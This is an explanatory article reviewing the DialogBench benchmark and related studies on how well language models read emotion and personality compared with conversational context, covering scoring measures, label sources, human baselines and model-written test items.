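# How Well Large Language Models Read Emotion and Personality in Conversation Compared with Context

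## What a model must read in a conversation, and how this is tested

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. In conversation, a good reply depends on what the other person said earlier, how they feel, and sometimes what they are like. In *DialogBench*, Ou, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested 26 LLMs on twelve dialogue tasks and concluded that the models were generally better at understanding context than at perceiving emotion and personality. The researchers suggested that the models were weaker on emotion because the training that turns them into helpful assistants may favour completing tasks over reading feelings.

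The following invented exchange includes all of this. A user writes to an assistant, "They moved my interview to Monday at nine. Can you get my cover letter down to one page? I've rewritten it eleven times and it still sounds wrong." The assistant asks to see the letter. The user pastes it in and adds, "Leave the first paragraph alone, that one took me all weekend."

These two messages contain a fact (the interview is on Monday at nine) and an intent (the user wants a one-page letter with its first paragraph intact, a request spread over both messages). Both belong to the *dialogue context*, which is what the speakers have said so far, who said it, and what follows from it. *Context tracking* means using that context correctly. The user is also probably anxious, though they don't name the feeling in either message, and tired irritation would fit nearly as well. The messages may also reflect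 a lasting disposition, since someone who rewrites a letter eleven times could be a perfectionist, but they could also be an easygoing person who badly needs one particular job.

### Context, emotion and personality as test targets

Questions about context usually have an answer in the text. In one DialogBench item, two people compare holiday plans, and the model must choose from four dates when one of them leaves for Hawaii. One speaker mentions July 15th outright, so a reader can check the answer key against the chat. Researchers call the task of finding the value for a given field, such as a departure date, *slot filling*. A related task, *intent classification*, is to identify which action the user wants to take.

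*Emotion detection* means naming the emotion a speaker has or shows at a given point in a conversation. *Emotion recognition in conversation* (ERC) is the task of labeling every utterance in a dialogue this way. Emotions are brief, so the user with the cover letter may feel relieved two messages later. Often the words do not state the emotion, and a reader must infer this *hidden emotion* from the situation.

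Reading emotion depends partly on reading context. Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *Utterance-level Dialogue Understanding*, note that short replies like "okay" or "no" can express different emotions depending on what came before. They trained classifiers with and without access to the surrounding utterances. Including them raised the emotion score on a set of acted dialogues from 54 to 64 out of 100, and the intent score on a set of conversations about booking hotels, trains and restaurants from 86 to 96. Those classifiers predate today's LLMs, but LLMs probably depend on context too. If so, some of their mistakes about emotion come from misreading the context.

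Personality is harder to link to any particular passage of text. Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026), in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, distinguish traits, the patterns of thinking, feeling and behaving that persist over time and across situations, from states, the momentary expressions of those patterns. In earlier work they cite, differences between people accounted for only 18% to 33% of the variation in momentary states. The rest came from the same people behaving differently at different moments. A single chat is therefore a small and noisy sample of a trait, whether a person or a model reads it.

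The standard trait model in psychology is the *Big Five*: openness (curiosity and a taste for new ideas), conscientiousness (self-control and diligence), extraversion (energy and sociability), agreeableness (kindness and trust) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and distress). Some psychologists score neuroticism in reverse and call it emotional stability. Each trait is a continuous scale, usually measured with a questionnaire. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used the BFI-10, which has ten items, such as "tends to be lazy" and "is outgoing, sociable", that people rate from 1 to 5.

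This literature uses "personality" for two different skills. *Personality perception* is inferring a speaker's stable traits from what they say. *Personality following* is choosing or writing a reply that fits a given speaker's personality. DialogBench tests following by having the model pick the reply consistent with the personality shown in the dialogue. This requires some perception, but a model could recognise an introvert and still choose the wrong line for one. The 2023 conclusion about perceiving personality is therefore based on a test of personality following.

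### Base models and assistant models

A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict text. *Instruction tuning* is further training on examples of instructions and good responses, and it turns a base model into an *assistant model*, one meant to help users with tasks. Given the question "Is this user anxious?", a base model may continue with three more questions instead of answering, because lists of questions are common in text. For base models, Ou and colleagues therefore calculated the probability the model gave each answer option and counted the most probable one as its choice. They asked the assistant models for the letter of the right option. They tested 13 models of each kind, all *zero-shot*, which means without examples of the task or training for it.

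### Accuracy, F1, kappa and r

*Accuracy* is the share of questions that a model gets right, and it means little without the chance level, which is the score expected from random guessing. An accuracy of 55% is well above chance on four-option questions, where guessing averages 25%, but only slightly above it on yes-or-no questions, where guessing averages 50%.

A model can also score well without skill when one answer is common. Suppose eight of ten messages are neutral and two are sad. Model A answers "neutral" every time. Model B labels seven neutral messages and one sad message correctly, but swaps the labels of the other two. Both models have an accuracy of 80%.

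The *F1 score* distinguishes the two models. For each label, it combines precision and recall using the formula 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For "sad", precision is the share of messages the model called sad that were sad, and recall is the share of sad messages that the model called sad. Model B has a precision and a recall of one half on "sad", so its F1 is 0.50 on that label, and it scores 0.875 on "neutral". Model A never answers "sad", so it scores 0 on that label and 0.89 on "neutral". *Macro F1* is the plain average over the labels, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. *Weighted F1* counts each label in proportion to how often it occurs.

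*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. It equals (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). Model A always answers "neutral", so its expected and observed agreement with the key are both 0.8, and its kappa is 0. Model B's expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so its kappa is (0.8 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

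| Measure | Model A (always "neutral") | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Macro F1 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.00 | 0.38 |

Researchers mostly evaluate estimates of numerical trait scores with *Pearson's r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. If three people rate their own extraversion at 2, 3 and 4 and a model estimates 3, 4 and 5, r is a perfect 1 although every estimate is one point too high. Adding a constant to all the scores leaves a correlation unchanged, as *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* notes. For this reason, *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025) also reports the mean absolute error, the average distance between estimate and true score, which increases when there is a constant bias.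 Estimates can also be close to the true scores and have no correlation with them. If four people rate themselves 3, 4, 3 and 4 and the model estimates 3, 3, 4 and 4, every estimate is within a point and half are exact, but r is 0.

Zhu and colleagues had LLMs estimate Big Five scores from interviews. The best results all came from GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, though on different traits. It matched the exact score for up to 42% of people and came within one point for up to 90%, but its highest kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.058, and its highest correlation (r) was 0.25. The model can therefore appear to read personality quite well or hardly at all, depending on which of these figures a summary quotes.

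Scores on different measures therefore can't be meaningfully subtracted from each other. If a model has an accuracy of 85% on context questions and a macro F1 of 0.45 on emotion, the 40-point difference doesn't show how much better it reads context than emotion. Model A's accuracy and macro F1 differ by 36 points on the same ten answers. In one of the tests by Ghosal and colleagues, the best emotion classifier had a weighted F1 of 59 and a macro F1 of 45 on identical output, even though both scores excluded the neutral utterances, which made up 83% of the data.

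### Whose label counts as correct

Every measure above compares a model's answers with an answer key, and for emotion and personality someone has to decide what the key contains. A *self-report label* is an emotion or trait score that a person gives themselves. An *observer label* comes from someone else who reads that person's words or watches them. Observers are much easier to hire, but they often disagree with each other. A larger problem is that they may agree and still miss what the person felt.

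For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users to submit a total of 729 of their own posts and tick the emotions that each post expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six outside readers and five LLMs then labelled each post. Agreement with the users' own labels ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Readers did well where the user had written "happy" or "thank you", and badly where the wording was flat. For example, one user introduced a new pet dove in two short, plain sentences and ticked love, excitement and optimism. Some users ticked "neutral" on posts that sounded emotional. Others had written their posts as replies in Reddit discussions, and the readers could not see that context.

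Posts are not conversations, but a study of customer-service dialogues, *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), found a similar distance. The participants' own emotion labels and those of outside annotators agreed with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21. (Alpha is a relative of kappa, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.)

It may also matter when people report their feelings. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared two collections of recorded speech in which both speakers and outside observers had rated how positive or negative the speaker felt. Agreement, measured with a relative of r that also penalises constant offsets, was about 0.30 in the first collection, where speakers rated themselves right after talking, and 0.78 in the second, where they rated themselves later while watching the recording. El-Tawil and colleagues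 think the timing likely explains the difference, and it makes sense that people watching themselves on video judge more like observers. But the speech in the second collection was acted and the speech in the first was not, so the comparison cannot show whether timing was the cause.

The evidence on personality is older and much larger. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, pooled studies covering 44,178 people. People's self-ratings correlated with family members' ratings of them at .37 to .48, depending on the trait, and with strangers' ratings at .08 to .22. Strangers agreed with one another better than with the person they were rating (.23 against .08 on emotional stability), which Connelly and Ones attribute partly to shared stereotypes. They also found that strangers agreed least when they had only text to go on, as most chatbots do, though this finding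 rests on just three or four samples per trait.

Self-reports are not necessarily the truth. Connelly and Ones found that other people's ratings predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did, and *Self-, other-, and meta-perceptions of personality* describes a continuing dispute over whether the gap between the two kinds of rating is measurement error or information. Testing a model against observer labels measures whether it reads people as other readers do, while testing it against self-reports measures whether it recovers what people say about themselves. A model can fail the self-report test because the text does not contain the answer, which seldom happens with questions about contextual facts such as a departure date.

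### The human baseline

A *human baseline* is the score that people reach on the same test items. It helps with this problem because people have to work from the same incomplete text. Suppose a model gets 80% of four-option questions about facts right and 70% of those about emotion, while people get 98% and 72%. The model scores lower on emotion than on facts, but it is 18 points behind people on facts and 2 points behind on emotion. Each comparison uses the same measure on the same items, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out.

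In the study by Li and colleagues, LLMs reached a macro F1 of only 0.40 against the writers' own labels, but human readers scored lower. Readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race reached 0.32, and readers who differed from the writer on at least two of these reached 0.28.

The reliability of a human baseline depends on the panel that produced it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, recommends that developers report how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, and how their test differed from the AI's. These details are worth reporting for any benchmark. For DialogBench, three experts answered 50 questions per task, while the models answered 700 to 900. With 50 questions, an observed human score of 92% is compatible with a true level from about 81% to 97%.

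Ou and colleagues also counted a question as correct for humans when at least two of the three experts got it right, which can make the human score higher than any single expert's. If each expert is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the panel is right 94% of the time. A model that scores 88% would then score below the panel but above every expert on it.

Which people the model is compared with matters at least as much. A model whose trait estimates correlate at .25 with self-reports does better than strangers and worse than family members on every Big Five trait in Connelly and Ones's data.

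## DialogBench: context, emotion and personality in one test

In 2023 most benchmarks measured how well a model completes tasks for a user. Ou and colleagues at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, wanted to know whether a model could hold the kind of conversation that makes a person come back. They thought this required understanding the context, using knowledge sensibly, and noticing the other person's emotions and personality when it matters. DialogBench covers all of these abilities in one test with one scoring rule, so scores on them can be compared.

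### How the team built the questions

DialogBench uses new conversations in English and Chinese, written by GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. The team did not use real conversations because they expected most public dialogues to be in LLMs' training data already, so a model might recall an answer instead of working it out.

For each task, GPT-4 was prompted to act as a test creator and write a dialogue between two people of at least ten turns (a turn is one utterance from each speaker), then a difficult multiple-choice question about it, with options, an explanation and the correct answer. The dialogues were often shorter than requested, averaging between 6.4 and 9.1 turns depending on the task, so DialogBench tests context only over short conversations.

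There are twelve tasks in four groups:

- **Correctness:** slot filling, intent classification, choosing a reply that uses a supplied text correctly, and choosing a reply that uses common sense correctly.
- **Coherence:** choosing the next reply, and choosing the line that is missing from a dialogue.
- **Consistency:** emotion detection, the personality task, classifying the relationship between the speakers, summarization, and natural language inference, which means deciding whether a statement follows from something a speaker said, contradicts it, or does neither.
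- **Safety:** spotting offensive remarks.

Several tasks have "generation" in their official names, but all twelve are multiple choice and scored by accuracy, so models never write their own replies.

GPT-4's first drafts kept returning to a few topics, so the team assigned each item one of 20 domains, half from daily life (cooking, shopping, neighbours) and half from fields of knowledge such as physics or medicine. The drafts also had almost no unpleasant characters. The team thought that such people are common in real life and that hostility makes a conversation harder to follow, so they told GPT-4 to give the speakers random personalities and to make some of them unfriendly, ironic or quarrelsome. Some of the models under test favoured particular answer letters, so the team shuffled the position of the right option.

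GPT-4 then checked its own work in a separate step. Given the dialogue, the question, the options and the intended answer, it had to reply "correct" or "incorrect" without any analysis. The team discarded the items GPT-4 marked incorrect, about 10% of the total, which left between 709 and 931 items per task.

### What an item looks like

The Hawaii conversation is the team's published example of slot filling. One speaker leaves for Hawaii on July 15th, and the other is going to a mountain village in Arizona "at the end of this month". The opening line shows that it is June. The four options are July 15th, mid-September, early August and late June.

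Only one of the wrong options is plausible: late June, which appears in the conversation as the date of the other person's trip. The team had told GPT-4 that every option must occur in the dialogue, but mid-September and early August do not. A model can therefore narrow four options to two just by looking for dates in the text. Choosing between those two requires tracking who is going where, which is context tracking, though not a very demanding case of it.

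To create an emotion item, GPT-4 first assigned each speaker one of eight emotions: disgust, fear, disappointment, neutrality, anger, sadness, joy or surprise. It then had to write a dialogue that reflected these emotions without naming them, and ask how one speaker felt about a particular event. The answer options were four of the eight emotions.

In an invented item in this format, two neighbours are talking about a street party. One baked for thirty guests and six came. She says there is plenty of cake left and next year she will buy a bag of crisps. The test-taker must choose whether she feels disappointment, sadness, anger or neutrality about the turnout. Most readers would pick disappointment, but sadness isn't wrong, and someone who knows her might pick anger.

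The answer key for such an item is the emotion GPT-4 chose before it wrote the conversation. It is neither a self-report label, since nobody felt the emotion, nor an observer label, since the conversation did not exist yet. If GPT-4 chose sadness and the dialogue came out closer to disappointment, the key most likely remained "sadness".

The way the team presented the dialogues may also matter. Assistant models received each one as if it were their own chat history, with one speaker's lines as the user's and the other's as the assistant's, followed by the question and an instruction to output only the letter. In the Hawaii item, this format makes the model the one going to Hawaii. That is harmless when the question is about a date but stranger when it is about a feeling, because developers often train assistant models to deny having feelings, and a model might lean towards "neutrality" for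 lines that appear to be its own. The published scores do not separate questions about the two speakers, so the size of this effect, if there is one, is unknown.

### The scores

The table gives the accuracy of people and GPT-4, and the average accuracy of the 13 assistant models, which include GPT-4. The tasks are sorted by how far GPT-4 fell short of people in English, with the largest gap first.

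| Task | People, English | GPT-4, English | Assistant average, English | People, Chinese | GPT-4, Chinese | Assistant average, Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotion detection | 92 | 73.9 | 45.6 | 94 | 61.9 | 43.2 |
| Next reply | 96 | 79.0 | 64.8 | 94 | 77.8 | 56.1 |
| Personality task | 90 | 76.8 | 44.5 | 96 | 72.8 | 41.2 |
| Relationship | 96 | 88.7 | 68.2 | 96 | 88.1 | 47.2 |
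| Missing line | 90 | 85.5 | 59.3 | 90 | 79.2 | 52.7 |
| Summarization | 96 | 92.4 | 72.2 | 98 | 90.2 | 64.2 |
| Natural language inference | 86 | 82.8 | 52.7 | 86 | 75.4 | 47.0 |
| Reply using common sense | 92 | 89.1 | 68.2 | 94 | 81.5 | 65.0 |
| Intent classification | 96 | 94.0 | 72.2 | 96 | 89.5 | 60.4 |
| Reply using a supplied text | 92 | 90.0 | 74.2 | 96 | 85.2 | 59.0 |
| Slot filling | 98 | 96.1 | 72.9 | 96 | 93.8 | 64.3 |
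| Offensive remarks | 86 | 84.5 | 53.8 | 84 | 83.2 | 49.0 |

Slot filling, intent classification and summarization are the clearest tests of context. On these three tasks, GPT-4 averaged 94.2% in English and people averaged 96.7%, a gap of 2.5 points. GPT-4 trailed people by 13 points on the personality task (76.8% against 90%) and by 18 points on emotion detection (73.9% against 92%).

The Chinese items show the same pattern with larger gaps. GPT-4 averaged 91.2% on the three context tasks, 5.5 points below people, but trailed them by 23 points on personality and 32 on emotion.

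The average assistant model did much worse than GPT-4 on everything, but it too did far better on context than on emotion or personality. In English it scored 72.4% on the three context tasks, 45.6% on emotion and 44.5% on personality. The Chinese figures are 62.9%, 43.2% and 41.2%. The averages don't hide exceptions either: in both languages, every one of the 13 assistant models scored lower on emotion than on the three context tasks, by at least 11 points. (The 13 base models had a higher average on English emotion items than the assistant models, 56.8% against 45.6%, and it was this that made the team suspect assistant training.)

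There is a real pattern in these numbers, but its meaning depends on how good the human baseline is, what the tasks measure, and who wrote the answer key.

### How far people were ahead

The human baseline counts an answer as correct if at least two of three experts got it right, which helps people most on the tasks where individual experts make the most mistakes. If each expert is right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, the panel is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. On emotion, a panel score of 92% then implies that a single expert would score about 83%, which cuts GPT-4's shortfall in English from 18 points to 9. On the personality task, a single expert would score about 80%, only 4 points ahead of GPT-4. On slot filling, a single expert would score about 92%, 4 points behind GPT-4.

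Experts tend to get the same ambiguous items wrong, so their mistakes aren't independent and the panel gains less than this. The fair figure lies between the two calculations. Emotion still trails context under both. The English personality gap becomes small, though, and the evidence for a personality gap comes mainly from the Chinese items, where the same correction still leaves GPT-4 about 15 points short.

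The 50 items per task that the experts answered are also the only human check on GPT-4's answer keys, and they cover about 6% of the benchmark. The experts agreed with 92% or 94% of the emotion keys, which they would not have done if the keys were arbitrary. This is the best evidence that most of the emotion items have a findable answer and that the models missed it.

### Following a personality is not perceiving one

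For the personality task, GPT-4 wrote a detailed personality for the second speaker, then a dialogue that breaks off just before that person's reply. The four options are all sensible replies and are supposed to differ only in the personality they express. The correct option is the one that matches the second speaker's personality.

The examinee probably did not have to infer the speaker's personality. DialogBench's question template has a field for information supplied with the question, "such as knowledge or personality", and the instructions to GPT-4 describe a test-taker who combines the dialogue with "the given speaker2's personality". The short definition of the task is vaguer and refers only to the personality characteristics of the dialogue context. But if the examinee reads a description such as "impatient, sarcastic, hates small talk" and then picks the sarcastic line, the task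 tests personality following rather than the ability to judge personality from conversation.

In their detailed analysis, Ou and colleagues correctly say that models are poor at "personality following", but their introduction and conclusion change this to "perceiving emotions and personality". No DialogBench item asks what a speaker is like, and none compares a model's judgement of a person with that person's own questionnaire or with the judgement of people who know them. The benchmark therefore supports only the emotion half of the famous sentence, with evidence that the models of 2023 were worse at detecting emotion than at tracking context. It contains almost no evidence either way about how well they perceived personality.

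It is also unclear why models did badly at following a personality. The options may be too alike, since a reply that an impatient person would give is often one that a patient person could give on a bad day. Assistant models might also avoid picking rude replies even when the character is rude, but this doesn't seem to be the reason, because GPT-4's Chinese score on the task hardly moved (from 72.8% to 73.5%) when the team stopped asking for unfriendly speakers.

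### Tasks that do not fit the pattern

In English, GPT-4 fell nearly as far short of people on choosing the next reply as it did on emotion. It scored 79.0%, 17 points below the human score of 96%. Choosing the next reply is a context task almost by definition. Under the instructions, the options should differ only in coherence, and a wrong option may be on a topic far from the conversation. GPT-4's low score therefore counts against the idea that models are good at context and bad at reading people.

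Small models did almost as well as GPT-4 on this task. Qwen-7B-Chat, an open model from Alibaba that trailed GPT-4 by 12 points on slot filling and by 54 on emotion, scored 77.7% on choosing the next reply, and InternLM-Chat-7B scored 77.1%. Models of such different ability all scored just below 80%, most likely because of something in the test items, such as a group of questions whose official answers no model chooses, or because of a preference that all assistant models share.

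Relationships are an exception in the other direction. The model has to choose the speakers' relationship from a list of 13, such as siblings, colleagues, or boss and employee. GPT-4, which wrote the dialogues, had instructions to show the relationship through tone, attitude and scene without stating it. Like emotion detection, which Ou and colleagues put in the same subgroup, the task requires reading people from indirect evidence. Yet GPT-4 scored 88.7% in English and 88.1% in Chinese, against 96% for people in both languages.

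Spotting offensive remarks is a similar task. Any offensive line must not be literally offensive, so the task tests whether the model notices a veiled insult. GPT-4 scored within two points of people in both languages.

GPT-4 could therefore pick up some of what speakers leave unsaid. It did fine on relationships and offensive remarks but had trouble naming emotions, matching replies to a personality, and continuing a conversation. The smaller models had trouble with more of the tasks. Questions about offensive remarks have two options, so guessing would score 50%, and the assistant models averaged 53.8% in English and 49.0% in Chinese. On Chinese relationship questions, they averaged 49 points below people, almost as far behind as on emotion.

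### What the unfriendly speakers did

The team tested GPT-4 on two altered versions of the Chinese benchmark. For one, they removed the instruction about unfriendly speakers from the prompt that generates the items. For the other, they skipped the filter.

| Chinese task | GPT-4, normal version | No unfriendly speakers | No filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotion detection | 61.9 | 73.4 | 55.1 |
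| Next reply | 77.8 | 91.0 | 75.0 |
| Missing line | 79.2 | 89.4 | 73.1 |
| Reply using a supplied text | 85.2 | 90.0 | 81.8 |
| Personality task | 72.8 | 73.5 | 72.4 |
| Relationship | 88.1 | 89.2 | 80.3 |
| Summarization | 90.2 | 91.3 | 89.1 |
| Slot filling | 93.8 | 94.3 | 87.3 |
| Offensive remarks | 83.2 | 84.6 | 70.9 |
| All twelve tasks | 81.5 | 85.3 | 77.3 |

When the dialogues had no unfriendly speakers, GPT-4 scored 12 points higher on emotion, 13 on the next reply and 10 on the missing line. Scores on eight of the twelve tasks changed by less than 2 points. This makes sense for questions of fact, since the speakers' friendliness doesn't affect something like a departure date.

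The emotion score probably rose because the eight labels overlap most in quarrels. An angry speaker may also be disgusted and disappointed, while a cheerful one is usually just cheerful. When a model picks the next reply in a quarrel, it may be unclear which of the four answers is most coherent, or a model trained to be polite may pick the conciliatory one. The scores don't show which of these explanations is right.

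Ou and colleagues conclude that unfriendly communication makes interaction harder. In friendly conversations, GPT-4's trouble with the next reply nearly disappears, with a score of 91.0% where people had scored 94% on the harder version. Its trouble with emotion remains, with a score of 73.4% where people had scored 94%. The largest counterexample to the general pattern depends mostly on hostile dialogues, while about two-thirds of the emotion gap remains without them.

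Some of the change may come from easier questions. The new version uses new items instead of the old ones with the rude people removed, and the experts never took it.

### GPT-4 as author, filter and examinee

GPT-4 wrote the dialogues and the answer keys, decided which items to keep, and then scored highest on the test. Two later studies of other benchmarks give an idea of how much a model's role in building a test can distort the result.

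In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven LLMs each write a benchmark and take all of them. To adjust for difficulty, they divided each model's score by the average score of a fixed group of models. This ratio was higher on a model's own benchmark than on a human-written one, by an average of 0.103 for mathematics and 0.058 for language understanding. If the group averages 60%, a difference of 0.058 is about 3.5 percentage points.

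Yuan and colleagues then separated three possible causes. Familiar wording and subject matter contributed a little. Wrong answer keys contributed the most, because a model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when answering, and scores a point for it. They accounted for 67% of the total for mathematics and 80% for language understanding.

The bias can be wider when a model also grades the answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three leading models write texts for translation and then judge the translations. On average, each model ranked its own first, though the bias was smaller when an independent program judged. They also found that a model's verbal habits matter most in languages with little training text, unlike English and Chinese. DialogBench's answers are letters and no model grades them, so the milder form of the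 bias applies.

These results suggest that GPT-4's overall lead is a few points too large. They don't obviously explain its weakness on emotion, since GPT-4 should have an advantage on every question it wrote. But this advantage may be larger on context than on emotion, which would exaggerate the difference between its scores on the two. When GPT-4 writes the key for a slot-filling question, it takes the answer from the dialogue, and it will probably find the same answer there during the test. When it writes an emotion question, it chooses the emotion first and then tries to convey it.

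This can only be part of the explanation. The other 12 assistant models wrote none of the items, yet in English they averaged 70.6% on the three context tasks and 43.3% on emotion.

Ou and colleagues designed the filter on the assumption that GPT-4 should be able to answer any correct item it had written. But GPT-4 disagreed with the key on 38% of the Chinese emotion items, all of which it had written and then approved. The weak point is the approval step, where GPT-4 saw the intended answer and only had to say whether it was acceptable, and many answers are acceptable when the question is about feelings. A reader who is told that the woman with the leftover cake is sad will probably agree, but the same reader, asked to choose an emotion, will probably say disappointed.

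The team took GPT-4's lower scores without the filter as proof that the discarded items were faulty. If the filter removed about 10% of the Chinese items, as it did overall, GPT-4 matched the answer key on roughly 40% of the discarded items and 82% of the rest. Faulty items would produce this gap, but so would sound items that are hard for GPT-4. Either way, the filter did not create the difference between context and emotion scores. On Chinese items, GPT-4's emotion score was 29 points below its average on the three context tasks with the filter and 33 points below it without.

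*The Oracle Has Spoken* (2025), an evaluation of dialogue skills in a family of open models called Pythia, contrasts DialogBench's synthetic multiple-choice questions with its own use of organic conversations. Characters written by an LLM may express emotions such as disappointment more clearly than real people do. If so, real conversations would be harder to read than DialogBench's, for people as well as for models.

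### Which models the averages describe

Apart from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, the assistant models in the test were small, with between 6 and 16 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The team had a limited budget and left out assistant models above 20 billion. The paper's general statement about what "LLMs" are good and bad at therefore applies mostly to eleven small open models from 2023.

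Some of their scores suggest that the model did not take the test properly. Qwen-7B-Chat scored 84.5% on English slot filling but 20.3% on English emotion items, below the 25% expected from guessing. It scored 49.7% on the Chinese emotion items, so in English it was probably mishandling the format or repeating one answer. Scores like this lower the English average.

The gap between context and emotion scores did not shrink steadily as models improved. In English, the eleven small models scored 28 points lower on emotion than on the three context tasks, and GPT-4 scored 20 points lower. In Chinese, the gap was 18 points for the small models and 29 points for GPT-4. The comparison is hard to interpret because the small models' emotion scores were already close to the guessing level and had little room to fall further.

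### Has anyone repeated the test?

DialogBench seems to have been run again only once, in a side experiment in *V-VAE* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a paper that develops a method for making chatbots sound more human. The experiment used seven of the twelve tasks, apparently in Chinese, and left out the personality and next-reply tasks. It tested Meta's LLaMA3-8B and two Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

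Before further training, Qwen-14B scored 75.8% on summarization but only 26.2% on emotion, about what guessing would give. Qwen-7B scored 58.6% on summarization and 30.7% on emotion. LLaMA3-8B scored 1.4% on summarization, far below what guessing would give, so it must have failed to return usable answers. Lin and colleagues attribute the low score to the model's limited exposure to Chinese.

They then trained the models further on chats in which human annotators had rewritten the stilted replies. With the best version of this training, Qwen-14B's emotion score rose to 47.0%. Its slot-filling score rose even more, from 53.2% to 80.8%, so the improvement was not specific to emotion. The training may have mostly taught the model to answer in the expected way.

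The 2023 pattern thus reappears in two models of one family, on part of the test. Even this replication is shaky, because Lin and colleagues reported 30.7% for Qwen-7B on emotion, 19 points below the 49.7% that Ou and colleagues reported for Qwen-7B-Chat. The two teams may have used different versions of the model. Lin and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini, a newer and stronger OpenAI model, but reported its results only on their own benchmark.

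Nobody appears to have published DialogBench scores for a leading model of 2025 or 2026. Kwai (Kuaishou's name abroad) provides the test items and code on GitHub, where the project page still describes the original test. The peer-reviewed version, which Ou and colleagues presented at a computational linguistics conference in June 2024, has the same English scores for GPT-4 as the first version.

These scores are out of date, since "GPT-4" in the tables is the March 2023 version and "ChatGPT" is GPT-3.5 as of June 2023. Both had to answer with a letter immediately, whereas current models usually reason first, which might help a great deal with a question like the one about the cake. A current model could quite possibly score above 90% on the emotion items, but it could also stall at 80% because the answer keys for the rest are debatable.

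Rerunning DialogBench would not settle this cleanly, because newer models may well have seen its items in training. The team wrote new dialogues so that no model could have seen the answers, and said that such a benchmark needs frequent updates, but the items have been on the public web since then.

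## Whether assistant training weakens the reading of emotion

Ou and colleagues suspected that assistant training weakens the reading of emotion because the average base model beat the average assistant model by 11 points on DialogBench's English emotion items, although the assistants did better on ten of the other eleven tasks. They think instruction tuning focuses on completing tasks, "abandoning the ability to perceive emotions". In the body of the paper they say this "might" explain the gap, but in the abstract they present it as a result.

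Assistant training could plausibly weaken the reading of emotion. Instruction-tuning examples are mostly requests paired with good answers, so a model learns to look for what the user wants done. Few of these examples reward noticing that the person with the cover letter is anxious. Ou and colleagues also found that the assistant models did worse on Chinese dialogues about daily life (52.1%) than on those about fields of knowledge (56.1%), and suspected the same cause. But they gave these figures only for assistant models, so the difference may have existed before tuning, or the daily-life questions may be harder.

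The 11-point gap also compares different sets of models. GPT-4 and ChatGPT raise the assistant average but have no base version in the test, and the two largest base models have no assistant version. A better comparison uses only models that appear in both forms.

### Six models before and after tuning

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the six models that DialogBench tested in both base and assistant versions.

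| Model | English emotion: base | English emotion: assistant | English intent: base | English intent: assistant | Chinese emotion: base | Chinese emotion: assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-7B | 56.7 | 20.3 | 59.2 | 79.8 | 59.7 | 49.7 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 70.0 | 54.8 | 59.0 | 81.4 | 67.2 | 55.8 |
| InternLM-7B | 58.1 | 46.4 | 58.5 | 80.4 | 69.9 | 51.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.9 | 47.7 | 66.3 | 70.0 | 57.2 | 40.6 |
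| Baichuan-13B | 50.7 | 49.1 | 61.1 | 71.5 | 39.6 | 49.8 |
| MOSS | 47.3 | 22.9 | 51.0 | 47.2 | 60.5 | 13.5 |

Qwen-7B fits the conjecture best. After tuning, it was 21 points better at identifying what a speaker wants but 36 points worse at identifying what they feel. Baichuan2-13B and InternLM-7B show the same pattern with smaller losses.

The other three models fit less well with the idea that tuning trades emotional perception for task skill. Baichuan-13B hardly changed on the English emotion items and gained 10 points on the Chinese ones. Mistral-7B lost 10 points on English emotion, but it also lost 19 on English slot filling (from 83.6% to 64.4%), a pure context task that should have improved under such a trade. MOSS got worse at emotion, intent and slot filling alike.

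The personality task is a bigger problem for the conjecture. In their appendix, Ou and colleagues speculate that the assistant role weakens personality following as well as emotional perception. But in their English results, the average score on the personality task rose from 20.4% for base models to 44.5% for assistant models, with an increase in all six pairs. The average score on the task about relationships between speakers, which also requires reading people, rose from 41.8% to 68.2%.

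### Two kinds of model, two kinds of test

Ou and colleagues changed the test along with the model. They compared the options' probabilities for base models but asked assistant models for a letter. For base models the exact measure was *perplexity*, which is lower the less surprising the model finds a text. For an option made of *n* tokens (words or pieces of words) to which the model gives the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

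perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

The perplexity of a one-token option is 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives it. In the example of the woman with the leftover cake, if "disappointment" and "sadness" are single tokens with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, their perplexities are 50 and 100, so "disappointment" is chosen over "sadness". The model is never shown the four options together, and the method always produces an answer.

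An assistant model saw all four options and could score lower for reasons unrelated to how well it reads emotion. It could misunderstand the instruction, favour one option's letter, or mistake a question about a speaker's feelings for one about its own, because the dialogue appeared as its own chat history.

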